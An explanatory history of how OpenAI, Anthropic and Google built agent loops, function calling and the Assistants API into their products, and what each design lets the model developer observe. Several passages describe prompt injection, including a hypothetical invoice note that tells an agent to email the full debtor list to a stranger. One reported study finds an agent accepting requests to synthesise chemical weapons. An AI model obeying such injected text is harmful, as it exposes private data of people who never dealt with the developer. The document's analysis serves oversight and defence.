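# How AI developers brought agent building into their own APIs, 2023–2025, and what it let them see

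## Open agent scaffolds in early 2023 and what reached the model developer

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it, but it cannot open a web page, query a database or send an email by itself. An AI agent, in the sense that spread during 2023, is a language model plus ordinary code that acts on what the model writes. For example, the model writes a request to query a database, the code runs the query and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next line. This cycle is called the agent loop. Programmers call the code around the model a scaffold. It calls the model repeatedly and supplies it with tools, memory or a plan.

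In early 2023 the best-known agent scaffolds were open-source projects by outsiders, such as LangChain, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Between June 2023 and the end of 2025 the model developers, the companies that train the models and run the servers behind them, built the same patterns into their own products. The main ones were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This changed how people build agents, and it also affects oversight. An agent can send hundreds of emails before anyone reads the first, and the model developer is one of the few outside parties that could notice. How much it can notice depends on who wrote the agent's loop and where the loop runs.

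Model developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program pass data and instructions to another. OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to other companies' software through an API on 1 March 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) gave the example of a marketing program that asks an AI tool to translate its copy. In each exchange, called a request, the customer (any company or person that builds something on the API) sends text and a secret key that identifies its account. OpenAI's servers run the model on the text and return the continuation. The model stays on OpenAI's machines, but in the spring of 2023 the scaffold ran on the customer's.

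### The ReAct cycle

The best-known recipe for an agent loop came from an academic paper, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In the usual setup, an agent at step t has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which lists every observation o and action a so far. The agent uses this context to choose its next action from a set A, which might be a handful of search commands. *ReAct* enlarged the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of ordinary language. An item âₜ from L, which the paper calls a thought, does not affect the outside world and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where the model can use it when writing its next real action.

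The main ReAct experiments needed no additional training. Each prompt began with a few handwritten worked examples, six for question answering and three for fact checking, and PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, continued in the same format. For these two tasks, the model had three commands, which let it search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer.

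In one of the hand-written examples, the question is the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought is a plan to find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. The first action is a search for the orogeny, and the observation is the opening of an article that doesn't mention the eastern sector. The second thought is to look up that phrase, and the lookup returns a sentence about the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page on which the name refers to two different regions. The fourth thought is that the relevant region is the one in the United States, and the fifth gives its elevation range, about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The last action is to finish with that answer. Every thought, action and observation stays in the text, in order, above whatever the model writes next.

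ReAct's gains on these two tasks were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% without the thoughts and 29.4% without the actions, when the model reasoned from memory. On the fact-checking set, it got 60.9% right, compared with 58.9% and 56.3% for the same two variants. Its advantage was larger on two other tasks, where it beat systems with task-specific training by 34 percentage points in a text-based game called ALFWorld and by 10 in a simulated web shop.

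*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation. It attributed the performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted the results. This is a good reason to distrust ReAct as a planner, but it did little to slow the spread of the format, since anyone who could type out an example could build an agent. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still explains agents by the same cycle, with all earlier actions and observations as context for the next step.

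### LangChain, AutoGPT and BabyAGI

LangChain, Harrison Chase's framework, packaged the cycle for programmers, and OpenAI itself published a guide to it. The prompt in OpenAI's *How to build a tool-using agent with LangChain* begins by listing the tools, one to a line, each with a name and a plain description of when to use it. It then sets out the format, which is a question followed by repeated rounds of thought, action, action input, and observation. When the model replies, a few lines of the customer's code search the reply for "Action:" and "Action Input:" and treat what follows as the name of a tool and its argument. The code also instructs the API to stop the model before it begins a line with "Observation:". Otherwise the model, which only continues text, could make up the search result itself. The scaffold runs the search, pastes in the real result, and sends the whole text back.

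In this design, a tool was a convention for how text was written. The API in spring 2023 had no way to mark part of the text as a command or a result.

Toran Bruce Richards uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. AutoGPT was closer to a finished product than LangChain, which was a kit of parts. A person typed in a name, a role and a short list of goals, and the program ran GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, in a loop. Weng's (2023) survey of such systems reprints AutoGPT's instructions to the model, which list twenty commands, including searching Google, editing files, running Python code, starting another agent and sending a tweet. They forbid the model to ask the user for help and require it to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with separate fields for its reasoning, its plan, its criticism of itself and the command to run.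 *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses AutoGPT's sequence of reasoning, plan, criticism and action as its example of what a scaffold does.

BabyAGI, by the venture investor Yohei Nakajima, worked from a to-do list. The 105-line program took the first task on the list and prompted the model to carry it out. It then prompted the model to create new tasks based on the result, and a third time to put the list in order. The program repeated these steps with no end point. That first version had few ways to act on anything. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* described an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

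These projects also gave the model more memory than one prompt could hold, usually with a vector database. An embedding model turns each passage of text into a long list of numbers (1,536 in OpenAI's guide), and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database stores the lists and, for any new question, returns the stored passages whose numbers are closest. In Weng's scheme this is the agent's long-term memory, and the text of the current prompt is its short-term memory. AutoGPT and BabyAGI both used Pinecone, a commercial service. LangChain's guide replaced it with FAISS, which is free and runs on the customer's own machine. In both cases the memory was outside the model developer's servers, and only the passages that the scaffold retrieved and added to a prompt went on to OpenAI.

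People at the time grouped open agent scaffolds with OpenAI's own tools. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) included AutoGPT, BabyAGI, ReAct and LangChain's agents alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins.

### An invoice agent, request by request

Suppose a small wholesaler wants an agent that finds overdue invoices and emails each buyer a reminder. In the spring of 2023, its programmer builds the agent on OpenAI's API, using a ReAct scaffold in the LangChain style. The agent has three tools, which query the accounting database, look up a buyer's email address, and send an email. All three run on the wholesaler's computers. Two buyers are late paying, and the agent needs six requests to the API.

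| Request | What the scaffold sends to OpenAI | What the model writes back | What happens at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, descriptions of the three tools, the task | A thought, and a call for all unpaid invoices past their due date | The query runs and finds two |
| 2 | All of request 1, the model's reply, both invoices with names and amounts | A thought, and a call for the first buyer's address | The lookup runs |
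| 3 | All of request 2, the reply, the address | The full text of the first reminder, and a call to send it | The email goes out |
| 4 | All of request 3, the reply, the word "sent" | A call for the second buyer's address | The lookup runs |
| 5 | All of request 4, the reply, the second address | The full text of the second reminder, and a call to send it | The email goes out |
| 6 | All of request 5, the reply, the word "sent" | A final answer: two reminders sent | The loop ends |

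Each request repeats the one before it because the chat API kept no state. OpenAI's servers ran the model only on the text in the current request, so to continue a conversation the customer had to include the earlier replies in every new request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* still documents this method for the API. If the wholesaler's scaffold had sent only the word "sent" in request 4, the model could not have worked out what had gone to whom.

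In an example from OpenAI's LangChain guide, an agent finds the population of Canada in 2023. The user then asks, "How many in 2022?", and the scaffold sends the question to the model without the earlier exchange. The agent searches for "2022 events", then for "2022 calendar", and after one more try it apologizes and gives up. In the next version, the scaffold includes the last two turns of the conversation in each prompt, and a follow-up question about Mexico works.

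Long before any company hosted an agent's tools, OpenAI was receiving much of what the agent read and wrote. In the wholesaler's case, the buyers' names, debts and addresses and the wording of both letters all passed through its servers, most of them several times. OpenAI missed only the results that the customer's code left out of the prompt. If the database query had returned forty columns and the scaffold had passed on three, OpenAI would have received three.

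But this material reached the model developer as undifferentiated text. The code in OpenAI's guide puts the instructions, the question, the model's earlier thoughts and every search result into a single message labelled as coming from the user, so a row from the accounts reaches the server in the same form as a sentence from the programmer.

### Where the loops broke

The same arrangement explains most of the ways these agents failed. Weng observed that much of the code in the agent demos only parsed the model's output, because models made formatting errors and occasionally refused an instruction. In the LangChain guide, a reply without the expected "Action:" line raises the error "Could not parse LLM output", and a comment in the code suggests handing such cases to a person or sending a canned response. In the wholesaler's case, if the model writes that it will now email the second buyer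 but leaves out the "Action:" line, the run stops after only the first reminder has been sent.

Some agents also got stuck in loops. Yao and colleagues examined fifty of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that includes a failure specific to ReAct in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. They capped runs at seven steps for questions and five for fact checks, since more steps did not help. Reflexion, a follow-up method that Weng describes, stops and restarts a run when a series of identical actions produces identical results. In ALFWorld, Shinn and Labash found this failure more often than runs that took too long. BabyAGI had no step limit, so it kept running and adding to the API bill until somebody stopped it.

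The third problem is that each request is longer than the one before. If the instructions take up P words and each step adds s words, request number k contains P + (k − 1)s words. A run of K requests sends KP + sK(K − 1)/2 words in all, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. A model can take in only so much text at once, and AutoGPT's instructions put the limit on short-term memory at about 4,000 words. If the wholesaler's instructions run to 500 words and each step adds 150, request 25, in which the agent is to write its twelfth reminder, comes to 4,100 words.

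The scaffold may then crash, or it may drop the oldest steps. AutoGPT's instructions tell the model to save anything important to files at once. An agent that loses its early steps can forget which buyers it has already written to and write to them again. After steps are dropped, no single request contains the full history, so the model developer's record is also split across requests.

### Five kinds of information

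Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They focus on deployed agents because testing before release does not capture what people add afterwards, such as tools or a scaffold. This is a difficulty for any safety framework (a model developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires). They assign much of the work of providing visibility to the deployer, the entity that operates a system and serves it to users. When somebody runs AutoGPT on GPT-4, the deployer is OpenAI. They point out that a deployer can by default see everything that goes into and comes out of its system, though it may choose not to store it.

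The default provides less than it seems to. Visibility into an agent on an API consists of at least five separate things, and a model developer can have one without the others.

OpenAI received plenty of content, meaning the words themselves. Although the chat API was stateless, OpenAI also kept records of what passed through it. *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* set a default retention period of thirty days and ended the use of API data for training unless a customer opted in. According to Gizmodo (2023), OpenAI and its contractors could access the data during those thirty days to identify abuse. More content is not always better, because it can expose people who have never dealt with OpenAI, such as those whose debts appear in the wholesaler's prompts. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents amounts to information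 about the people. One of the milder options they describe is a filter that checks traffic as it passes and stores nothing.

Structure in a request shows which words are instructions, which are a tool's name and arguments, and which are a result that came back from outside. Without it, OpenAI would have had to guess from the text how many agents on its API could send email in April 2023. One customer might write "Action: send_email", another might follow AutoGPT and put a command in JSON, and a third might invent its own format. A classifier, which could be another language model, can make decent guesses, but it has to infer them from text that customers were free to format as they liked.

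The chat API did not require a label showing which requests belonged to the same piece of work. A patient analyst could still match up the invoice agent's six requests, since request 5, for example, begins with a copy of request 4. BabyAGI's requests were harder to match because every cycle sent separate prompts for doing a task, adding tasks and sorting the list, and the connection between them was kept in the customer's code and in Pinecone. AutoGPT could also start further agents with their own prompts.

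Weng describes an experiment in which Boiko and colleagues built an agent for scientific research and asked it to synthesise substances from a list of known chemical weapons. The agent accepted four of eleven requests. It refused two based on the prompt alone and five only after a web search. In those five cases, the information that led to the refusal seems to have appeared partway through the run, so someone who checked only the opening prompts would have missed it.

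Whether a company could confirm an agent's action depended on where the action ran. When the wholesaler's scaffold returned the word "sent" to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could not tell from that text whether the email had gone out or the programmer was testing with a dummy tool that always returns "sent". The company that handled the wholesaler's email could confirm that it was sent, but could not see the model's reasoning or the invoices. Chan and colleagues likewise note that a tool provider learns only about the outputs that concern its own service. In 2023, no one outside the wholesaler had both the proof that the email was sent and the reasoning and invoices behind it.

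Finally, the developer could not always tell who the user was. Each request carried a key that belonged to an account. A hobbyist who ran AutoGPT with a personal key was both the account holder and the user. At the wholesaler, many clerks might share one key, and a software firm that sold invoice agents to five hundred wholesalers could serve them all through a single account. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to an agent's actions, with details such as its goals, its tools and the people responsible for it.

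Nothing of the kind existed in 2023, and OpenAI had just given up a cruder substitute, its pre-launch review of what developers built on its API. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on the day the chat API launched, Gizmodo reported. Dropping the review was meant to make things easier for developers, but it also meant that OpenAI lost a chance to learn what they were building, a few weeks before AutoGPT appeared.

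### ChatGPT plugins

On 23 March 2023, a week before Richards uploaded AutoGPT, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, its consumer product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) acknowledges the open projects in passing and shares their reasoning that a model can only "emit text", so another process is needed to follow any instructions in that text. OpenAI supplied that process for plugins.

Two of the ChatGPT plugins, a web browser and a code interpreter, ran on OpenAI's own systems. The browser searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and fetched pages. It could only make GET requests, which retrieve pages, so it could not submit forms. The code interpreter ran Python in a sealed environment without internet access and kept its working files for the length of a conversation. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, built the first third-party plugins. Each came with a manifest,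 a short machine-readable file that described what the plugin did and pointed to a formal specification of its API. ChatGPT put the documentation for the plugins a user had switched on into the model's context, and the model called them as needed. OpenAI also released the code for a retrieval plugin, which searched a vector database of the user's documents, so that others could host it themselves.

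If the wholesaler's clerk had done the invoices with ChatGPT plugins, one for the accounts and another for email, OpenAI would have had far more information than it got through the chat API. The clerk would have had a ChatGPT account, and all the steps would have belonged to one conversation. Calls to the email plugin would have followed a published specification, so OpenAI could have identified them as commands without interpreting prose. The email company's servers would still have sent the email, and OpenAI would have seen nothing of that step except the reply. OpenAI ran the actions itself only with the browser and the code interpreter, where it could also restrict them. It kept the browser from submitting forms and cut the code interpreter's sandbox off from the internet.

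OpenAI said it was releasing plugins gradually, first to a small group, so that it could study "their real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, or carry out prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in outside text such as a web page. An agent that reads a company's accounts and writes to its buyers carries the same risks, whoever hosts it.

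The plugins disappointed as a product. By June 2023, according to a blog post that later disappeared, Altman had said that they had not yet found product-market fit. Willison (2023), a programmer who followed the plugins closely, used OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter every day but had not taken to any of the third-party plugins. OpenAI had also promised to let API customers build plugins into their own applications after a trial period. In the meantime, programmers using the API were still pasting search results into prompts and extracting commands from the replies. In June 2023 OpenAI made tool calls a feature of the model for these programmers.

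## Function calling from June 2023: tool use becomes part of the model

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model it had opened to API customers in March. Both supported function calling. A function here is a named piece of the customer's code that takes a fixed set of inputs, called arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that the company had fine-tuned both models, or trained them further, to detect from the user's input when a function would help and to respond with JSON containing suitable arguments for it. Customers described their functions in a new request field, `functions`, and could use another, `function_call`, to make the model call a particular one.

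In OpenAI's first example, a user asks the software to invite Anya for coffee next Friday, and the model returns a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. In another, a question about last month's orders becomes a call to `sql_query`, whose only argument is a SQL database query, written as a string. A customer could also describe a function called `extract_people_data`, without ever writing it, just to get the names, birthdays and locations from a Wikipedia article in a consistent format.

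The Decoder's *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4 and GPT-3* summed up function calling as access to plugins through the API, which overstated what OpenAI offered. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software passed the model's call to the company behind the plugin, whereas in the API, OpenAI only returned the call to the customer.

Willison (2023), writing the same day, described the feature as the ReAct pattern run by models that OpenAI had trained for it. That is fair, since the loop had not changed. But customers no longer had to teach the model the format with instructions and worked examples in every prompt, because OpenAI had built the format into the training and the API.

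### The invoice agent with functions

The wholesaler's programmer can now throw away the ReAct prompt and describe the three tools instead. The descriptions use JSON Schema, a standard notation for stating which fields a piece of JSON has and what type of value goes in each. The email tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Email a buyer about an overdue invoice",
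  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "The buyer's email address"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "The text of the email"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The first request contains the task and the three descriptions. OpenAI's servers insert the descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions at the top of the model's context, in a syntax that the model has met in training. They therefore take up room in the context, and the customer pays for them as for any other text, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide. The model replies with a call to the function that finds overdue invoices, and the wholesaler's code runs the query and sends back the result. By the third request the model also has the first buyer's address, and the core of its reply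 is:

```json
{
  "content": null,
  "function_call": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": "{\"to\": \"accounts@harbourcafe.example\", \"body\": \"Invoice 1182 for £640 was due on 2 June. Please let us know when to expect payment.\"}"
  }
}
```

The arguments arrive as a string, which the customer's code must parse. The code then looks up `send_email` among its functions and runs it. In the next request it adds a message with the role "function", the function's name and the word "sent", and the model goes on to the second buyer. The chat API still kept no state, so the run still takes six requests, each of which resends the contents of the one before.

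The customer's code no longer has to search the model's text for an "Action:" line. The call has its own field, and the code only needs to check whether that field is there. The API also returns the reason the model stopped writing. In OpenAI's *Azure functions example*, which uses a later version of the format, this value is "tool_calls" when the model calls a function.

The new format also let the model act without first writing out a thought, which a ReAct scaffold had required before each action. kirenz's *OpenAI Function Calling* reproduces a reply from October 2023 in which the model calls a weather function for Boston and leaves the text field empty. The whole reply is 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Anyone who reviewed such a run could see exactly what the model had requested, but no stated reason for it.

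### The warning about tool output

OpenAI's announcement also warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions, as a proof-of-concept exploit had shown. OpenAI wrote that it was working on this and other risks. It advised customers to take in information only from trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm before any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. Willison pointed out that OpenAI was acknowledging prompt injection, "though not by name".

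The advice about trusted tools offers less protection than it seems to, because a trusted tool can return text written by an outsider. The wholesaler's accounting database is its own and seems trustworthy. But suppose buyers can add notes to their orders, which then appear on the invoices, and one buyer writes that the assistant should email the full list of debtors to a certain address. The database returns the note accurately. If the model follows it, the reply is a well-formed call to `send_email`, and the customer's code has no reason in the format to reject it.

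Asking for confirmation works better, because a clerk who sees a strange address can stop the email. But a clerk with forty reminders to approve may stop reading them, and an agent that waits for a person at every step saves less work. OpenAI had been able to stop its own ChatGPT browser from submitting forms, but with functions it could only recommend that the wholesaler build a confirmation step. It could not tell from the traffic whether the wholesaler had done so, because the message that returns a result has fields for the function's name and output but none for whether a person approved the action.

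### LangChain, AutoGPT and AgentGPT adopt the format

The open projects adopted function calling quickly. *Commit Graph*, a mirror of LangChain's log of code changes, shows a contributor adding an example of question answering with an "OpenAI Function Agent" on 19 June 2023, six days after the announcement. According to LangChain's *OpenAI functions*, the reason for the new agent was that function calling returned valid calls more reliably than a general text or chat API. The prompt became shorter as a result. Its fixed text is "You are a helpful assistant", followed by slots for the chat history, the user's question and the agent's work so far. In the sample run, the user asks what LangChain is, and the model calls a web search tool with the query "LangChain", then answers from the result.

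AutoGPT was already partway to function calling, since its instructions had required replies in JSON from the start. The list of changes in *v0.4.3-alpha* includes "OpenAI Functions Support" and a change to make JSON errors "more silent", which suggests that the old method had often failed. In its notes for the finished release, the AutoGPT team more cautiously described the work as preparation for future compatibility with function calling. AgentGPT, another open agent project, went further. In *v.0.8.0-beta*, its developers announced that their agents now used OpenAI functions, thanked LangChain for help, and credited the June models with large gains in speed.

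These projects kept their loops, memory and tool code, and gave up only their private command formats. Commands from different scaffolds could now reach OpenAI in the same field, so it no longer had to guess each customer's format.

According to LangChain's documentation, some open-source models had also adopted OpenAI's function-calling format and been fine-tuned in a similar way. A customer could therefore keep the scaffold, swap in one of these models and run everything on its own machines, without sending any data to a model developer.

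### Several calls in one reply

At its first developer conference, in November 2023, OpenAI let the model make several function calls in a single reply. The company's example was a driver asking the car to open a window and turn off the air conditioning, which had previously taken more than one round trip. To support this, OpenAI replaced the `functions` field with `tools` and gave each call an identifier so that the customer could match results to calls.

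With two late buyers, the model can look up both addresses in one reply and write both emails in the next, so the wholesaler needs four requests instead of six. With twelve, the one-at-a-time method needs 26 requests, while the new one could still finish in four if the model wrote all twelve emails in one reply. This also leaves less time to notice a mistake. Under the old method, someone watching the traffic might have caught a bad first email before the model wrote the second. Now all twelve could leave OpenAI's servers together, and only the wholesaler's code could hold any of them back. Customers had no setting to turn off simultaneous calls until June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

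### JSON that fits the schema

OpenAI introduced a second feature at the same conference, JSON mode, which ensured that a reply was valid JSON. Valid JSON has its brackets and commas in the right places, but it may still lack a field that the customer's code needs or contain one that the code does not expect. Function calls from the June models were not guaranteed to match the schema either. Willison found that they usually did, but there was always a chance that the output would not match or could not be parsed. Customers worked around this by retrying requests or adding open-source tools.

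On 6 August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a fix that makes calls match a function's schema when the customer adds `strict: true` to the function's description. In OpenAI's test on complicated schemas, a new version of GPT-4o with this feature scored 100%, while the GPT-4 model of June 2023 scored less than 40%. Most of the gain came from training the new model to understand complicated schemas, which alone brought it to 93%. The remaining seven points came from a change in how the servers pick the model's words.

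A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token t in its vocabulary a probability p(t), and the server draws one. With constrained decoding, the server first works out the set V of tokens that could come next without breaking the schema, then draws a token t from V with probability p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every u in V. If the schema asks for an object with a single field called "value", the reply may begin with an opening brace. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace is no longer in V.

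To compute V quickly, OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. Many other tools used finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory and may fail to match brackets in deeply nested JSON. Converting a new schema usually takes under ten seconds but can take up to a minute. OpenAI stores the result, so only the first request with that schema is delayed. The company credited open-source libraries, including outlines and jsonformer, with inspiring the work. Willison noted that jsonformer and a similar method in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, could already provide such guarantees for open-weight models, where anyone can access the step that chooses the next token.

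Those last seven points matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. A run with twelve late buyers involves 25 calls. If each call had an independent 93% chance of fitting its schema, all 25 would fit in only about 16% of runs. The wholesaler's schemas are far simpler than the ones in OpenAI's test, so its agent would do much better, but the chance of an error would still grow with each call.

A strict schema can also restrict the model's requests. OpenAI's example is a database function whose schema lists one permitted table and seven permitted columns, so the model cannot name any others. If the wholesaler's schema permitted only known buyers' addresses in the `to` field, a malicious note on an invoice could no longer make the model send the debtors' names to a stranger. A check in the wholesaler's own code would do the same.

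The guarantee covers only the form of the call. The model can still put the wrong buyer's address in the right field, or run out of space before the JSON is complete. It can also refuse, and the refusal then arrives in a separate field that the customer's software can detect. At launch, strict schemas did not work with several calls in one reply. OpenAI removed that restriction in May 2025 for models that customers had not fine-tuned.

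### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic opened its version, called tool use, to all its API customers as a beta in April 2024. The steps in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* are nearly the same as OpenAI's. The customer describes each tool with a name, a description and a JSON Schema. Claude replies with a block that contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, and the customer runs the tool and sends back the result. Anthropic stressed in the documentation that Claude had no built-in tools on Anthropic's servers, so customers had to supply every tool.

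Some of the differences affect what Anthropic receives. Tool results go back in a user message rather than under a separate role for tools. They sit in a block marked as a tool result, with the call's identifier and, if the tool failed, an error flag. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model at the time, always wrote out its reasoning before a call, so Anthropic and the customer could read the stated reason that was missing from kirenz's example. But sending back a result was optional. A customer who only wanted the call could stop there, and Anthropic would never learn what came of it.

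The documentation also described mistakes the models made. Claude tended to use one tool at a time, and when a prompt pushed it to use several at once, it might fill in dummy values for anything that depended on an earlier result. In the wholesaler's case, that would mean an email to a made-up address because the lookup had not finished. The smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku, tended to guess at missing inputs, while Opus was more likely to ask for them.

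Anthropic took tool use out of beta on 30 May 2024, on its API and on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The first use listed in Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools* was extracting names, dates and amounts from invoices. The Claude 3 models could not yet make parallel calls, but this had changed by 3 October, when Anthropic added a setting to turn them off.

Google offered function calling before Anthropic did. Crouse (2023) reported in *Google Adds Gemini Pro API to AI Studio and Vertex AI* that Google opened its Gemini Pro model to developers on 13 December 2023. A Japanese walkthrough from the same month, G-gen's *Vertex AI Gemini APIのFunction callingを触ってみた!!* (2023), describes function calling on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Okinawa, the model returns the name of a function with the place as an argument, and the customer's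 server fetches the forecast. In Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling*, the customer declares tools in a format compatible with OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services, and then supplies the output to the model. By the middle of 2024, customers of all three companies could build the same loop, with the model requesting a function call and the customer's code running it.

### What the model developer could count

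Function calling let a model developer see what an agent was able to do before it did anything, because the list of tools came with the request. A simple program could find every account whose agents had a function for sending email, count the calls to that function, and read the recipients from the `to` field, without a classifier to interpret prose. OpenAI's June 2023 announcement presented function calling as a way to connect models to tools more reliably, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI built the feature to monitor agents. Anthropic later did count tool calls.

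Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. The arrangement does not cover the strict schemas they supply for Structured Outputs, so OpenAI may keep the description of a tool even when it keeps none of the text that passes through the tool.

Counts of function calls can mislead, because customers decide what a function is. A call to `extract_people_data` appears in the log but changes nothing in the world, and Anthropic suggested a `record_summary` tool for customers who only wanted structured output. A call to `sql_query` can read a table or delete one, depending on the query string it contains. Since August 2025 OpenAI has also offered custom tools, which accept any text. The example in its guide is a tool that runs whatever Python code the model writes.

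Good engineering can also leave less information in OpenAI's records. OpenAI's guide advises customers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the customer's software has the order number from an earlier menu, `submit_refund()` should take no arguments. The guide also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other. These are sensible ways to avoid errors, but a wholesaler that followed them might end up with a single function, `send_reminders()`, which finds the late buyers, fills in a standard letter and sends it to all of them. OpenAI would then receive one call with no arguments for forty emails, and much less of the content than it got from the clumsy ReAct agent of the spring.

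The new fields also did not group an agent's requests. The identifier on a call connects it to its result, but no field marked the wholesaler's six requests as one job.

OpenAI still could not see the action itself. Its guide states that when the model calls a function, the customer must execute it and return the result. The guide's sample code for that step includes a `send_email` function for testing, which prints the recipient and the text on the programmer's screen and returns the status "sent" without sending an email.

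## The Assistants API of November 2023: memory, search and code execution move to the model developer's servers

With function calling, the wholesaler's programmer still had to write the loop, store the history, resend it with every request, and run a vector database if the agent had to search documents. On 6 November 2023, at the conference where it introduced parallel function calls, OpenAI offered to do most of this work on its own servers through the Assistants API, which it opened to all developers that day as a beta. OpenAI described the API in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) as its first step towards helping customers build "agent-like experiences".

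### Assistants, threads and runs

Customers worked with several kinds of objects that OpenAI stored, each with its own identifier. An assistant was a saved configuration with a model, instructions and a list of tools. A thread was a conversation made up of messages. To get an answer, the customer created a run, which applied one assistant to one thread. During the run, OpenAI's servers called the model as many times as needed and recorded each stage, either a message or a set of tool calls, as a run step. Threads did not belong to assistants, as OpenAI's *Assistants API Overview (Python SDK)* points out, so a customer could use one assistant on thousands of threads or several assistants on the same thread.

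Suppose the wholesaler's programmer moves the invoice agent to this API. The programmer creates the assistant once, with its instructions and the three function descriptions. Each Monday the wholesaler's code creates a thread, adds a message asking for reminders to all late buyers, and starts a run. With two late buyers and a model that makes parallel calls, the run goes like this:

| Status of the run | What happens at OpenAI | What the wholesaler's code does |
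|---|---|---|
| `queued`, then `in_progress` | The model reads the instructions and the message, and calls for the overdue invoices | Checks the status every half second or so |
| `requires_action` | The run waits | Runs the query and submits the two invoices |
| `in_progress`, then `requires_action` | The model calls for both buyers' addresses, and the run waits | Looks up both and submits them |
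| `in_progress`, then `requires_action` | The model writes both emails, and the run waits | Sends them and submits the word "sent" twice |
| `in_progress`, then `completed` | The model adds a message to the thread: two reminders sent | Reads the message |

At each pause, the pending calls are inside the run object. At the last one, the wholesaler's code would find something like this, with a second call for the other buyer:

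```json
{
  "id": "run_07",
  "assistant_id": "asst_reminders",
  "thread_id": "thread_monday",
  "status": "requires_action",
  "required_action": {
    "type": "submit_tool_outputs",
    "submit_tool_outputs": {
      "tool_calls": [{
        "id": "call_4",
        "type": "function",
        "function": {
          "name": "send_email",
          "arguments": "{\"to\": \"accounts@harbourcafe.example\", \"body\": \"Invoice 1467 for £380 was due on 1 November.\"}"
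        }
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The code runs the function and submits the result under the identifier `call_4`. It sends nothing else, because the thread supplies the rest.

The pause is also a good place for the confirmation step that OpenAI had recommended in June, since the emails cannot go out until the wholesaler's code acts. But according to OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive*, a run expires if the results do not arrive within roughly ten minutes of its creation. In the sample run in OpenAI's overview, the expiry time is exactly 600 seconds after the start and does not change when the customer submits a result. If the clerk approves the emails after eleven minutes and the code sends them anyway, the thread has no record of it, and the next run on that thread may email the same buyers again.

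### The parts of the scaffold that moved

Threads stored the conversation history that the scaffold had previously managed. In Microsoft's *OpenAI Assistants* (2023), an engineer compared the new API with an Android document chatbot he had just built over two blog posts. That chatbot had needed a lot of custom code to track the conversation, manage the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and split up documents for search. He expected future versions of the app to need only to remember a thread identifier and exchange questions and answers with the server.

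OpenAI called threads "infinitely long", but the documentation later set a limit of 100,000 messages. No model could process that much at once, so when a thread outgrew the context window, OpenAI's servers shortened some messages and then dropped the ones they ranked as least important. AutoGPT had left this problem to the model.

Customers wrote less code and sent less data over the network, but OpenAI still charged them for the tokens of the entire conversation history with each run, because the model still had to read it.

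Retrieval, a hosted tool, replaced the customer's embeddings and vector database. The customer uploaded files, and OpenAI split them into passages, then computed, stored and searched the embeddings. In the first version, the tool put short documents into the prompt whole and searched only the longer ones. In *Understanding the current Assistant Retrieval process*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quoted the documentation as saying that the tool added "all relevant content" to the model's context for the sake of quality. That customer could not tell whether the tool was searching the files or pasting them in.

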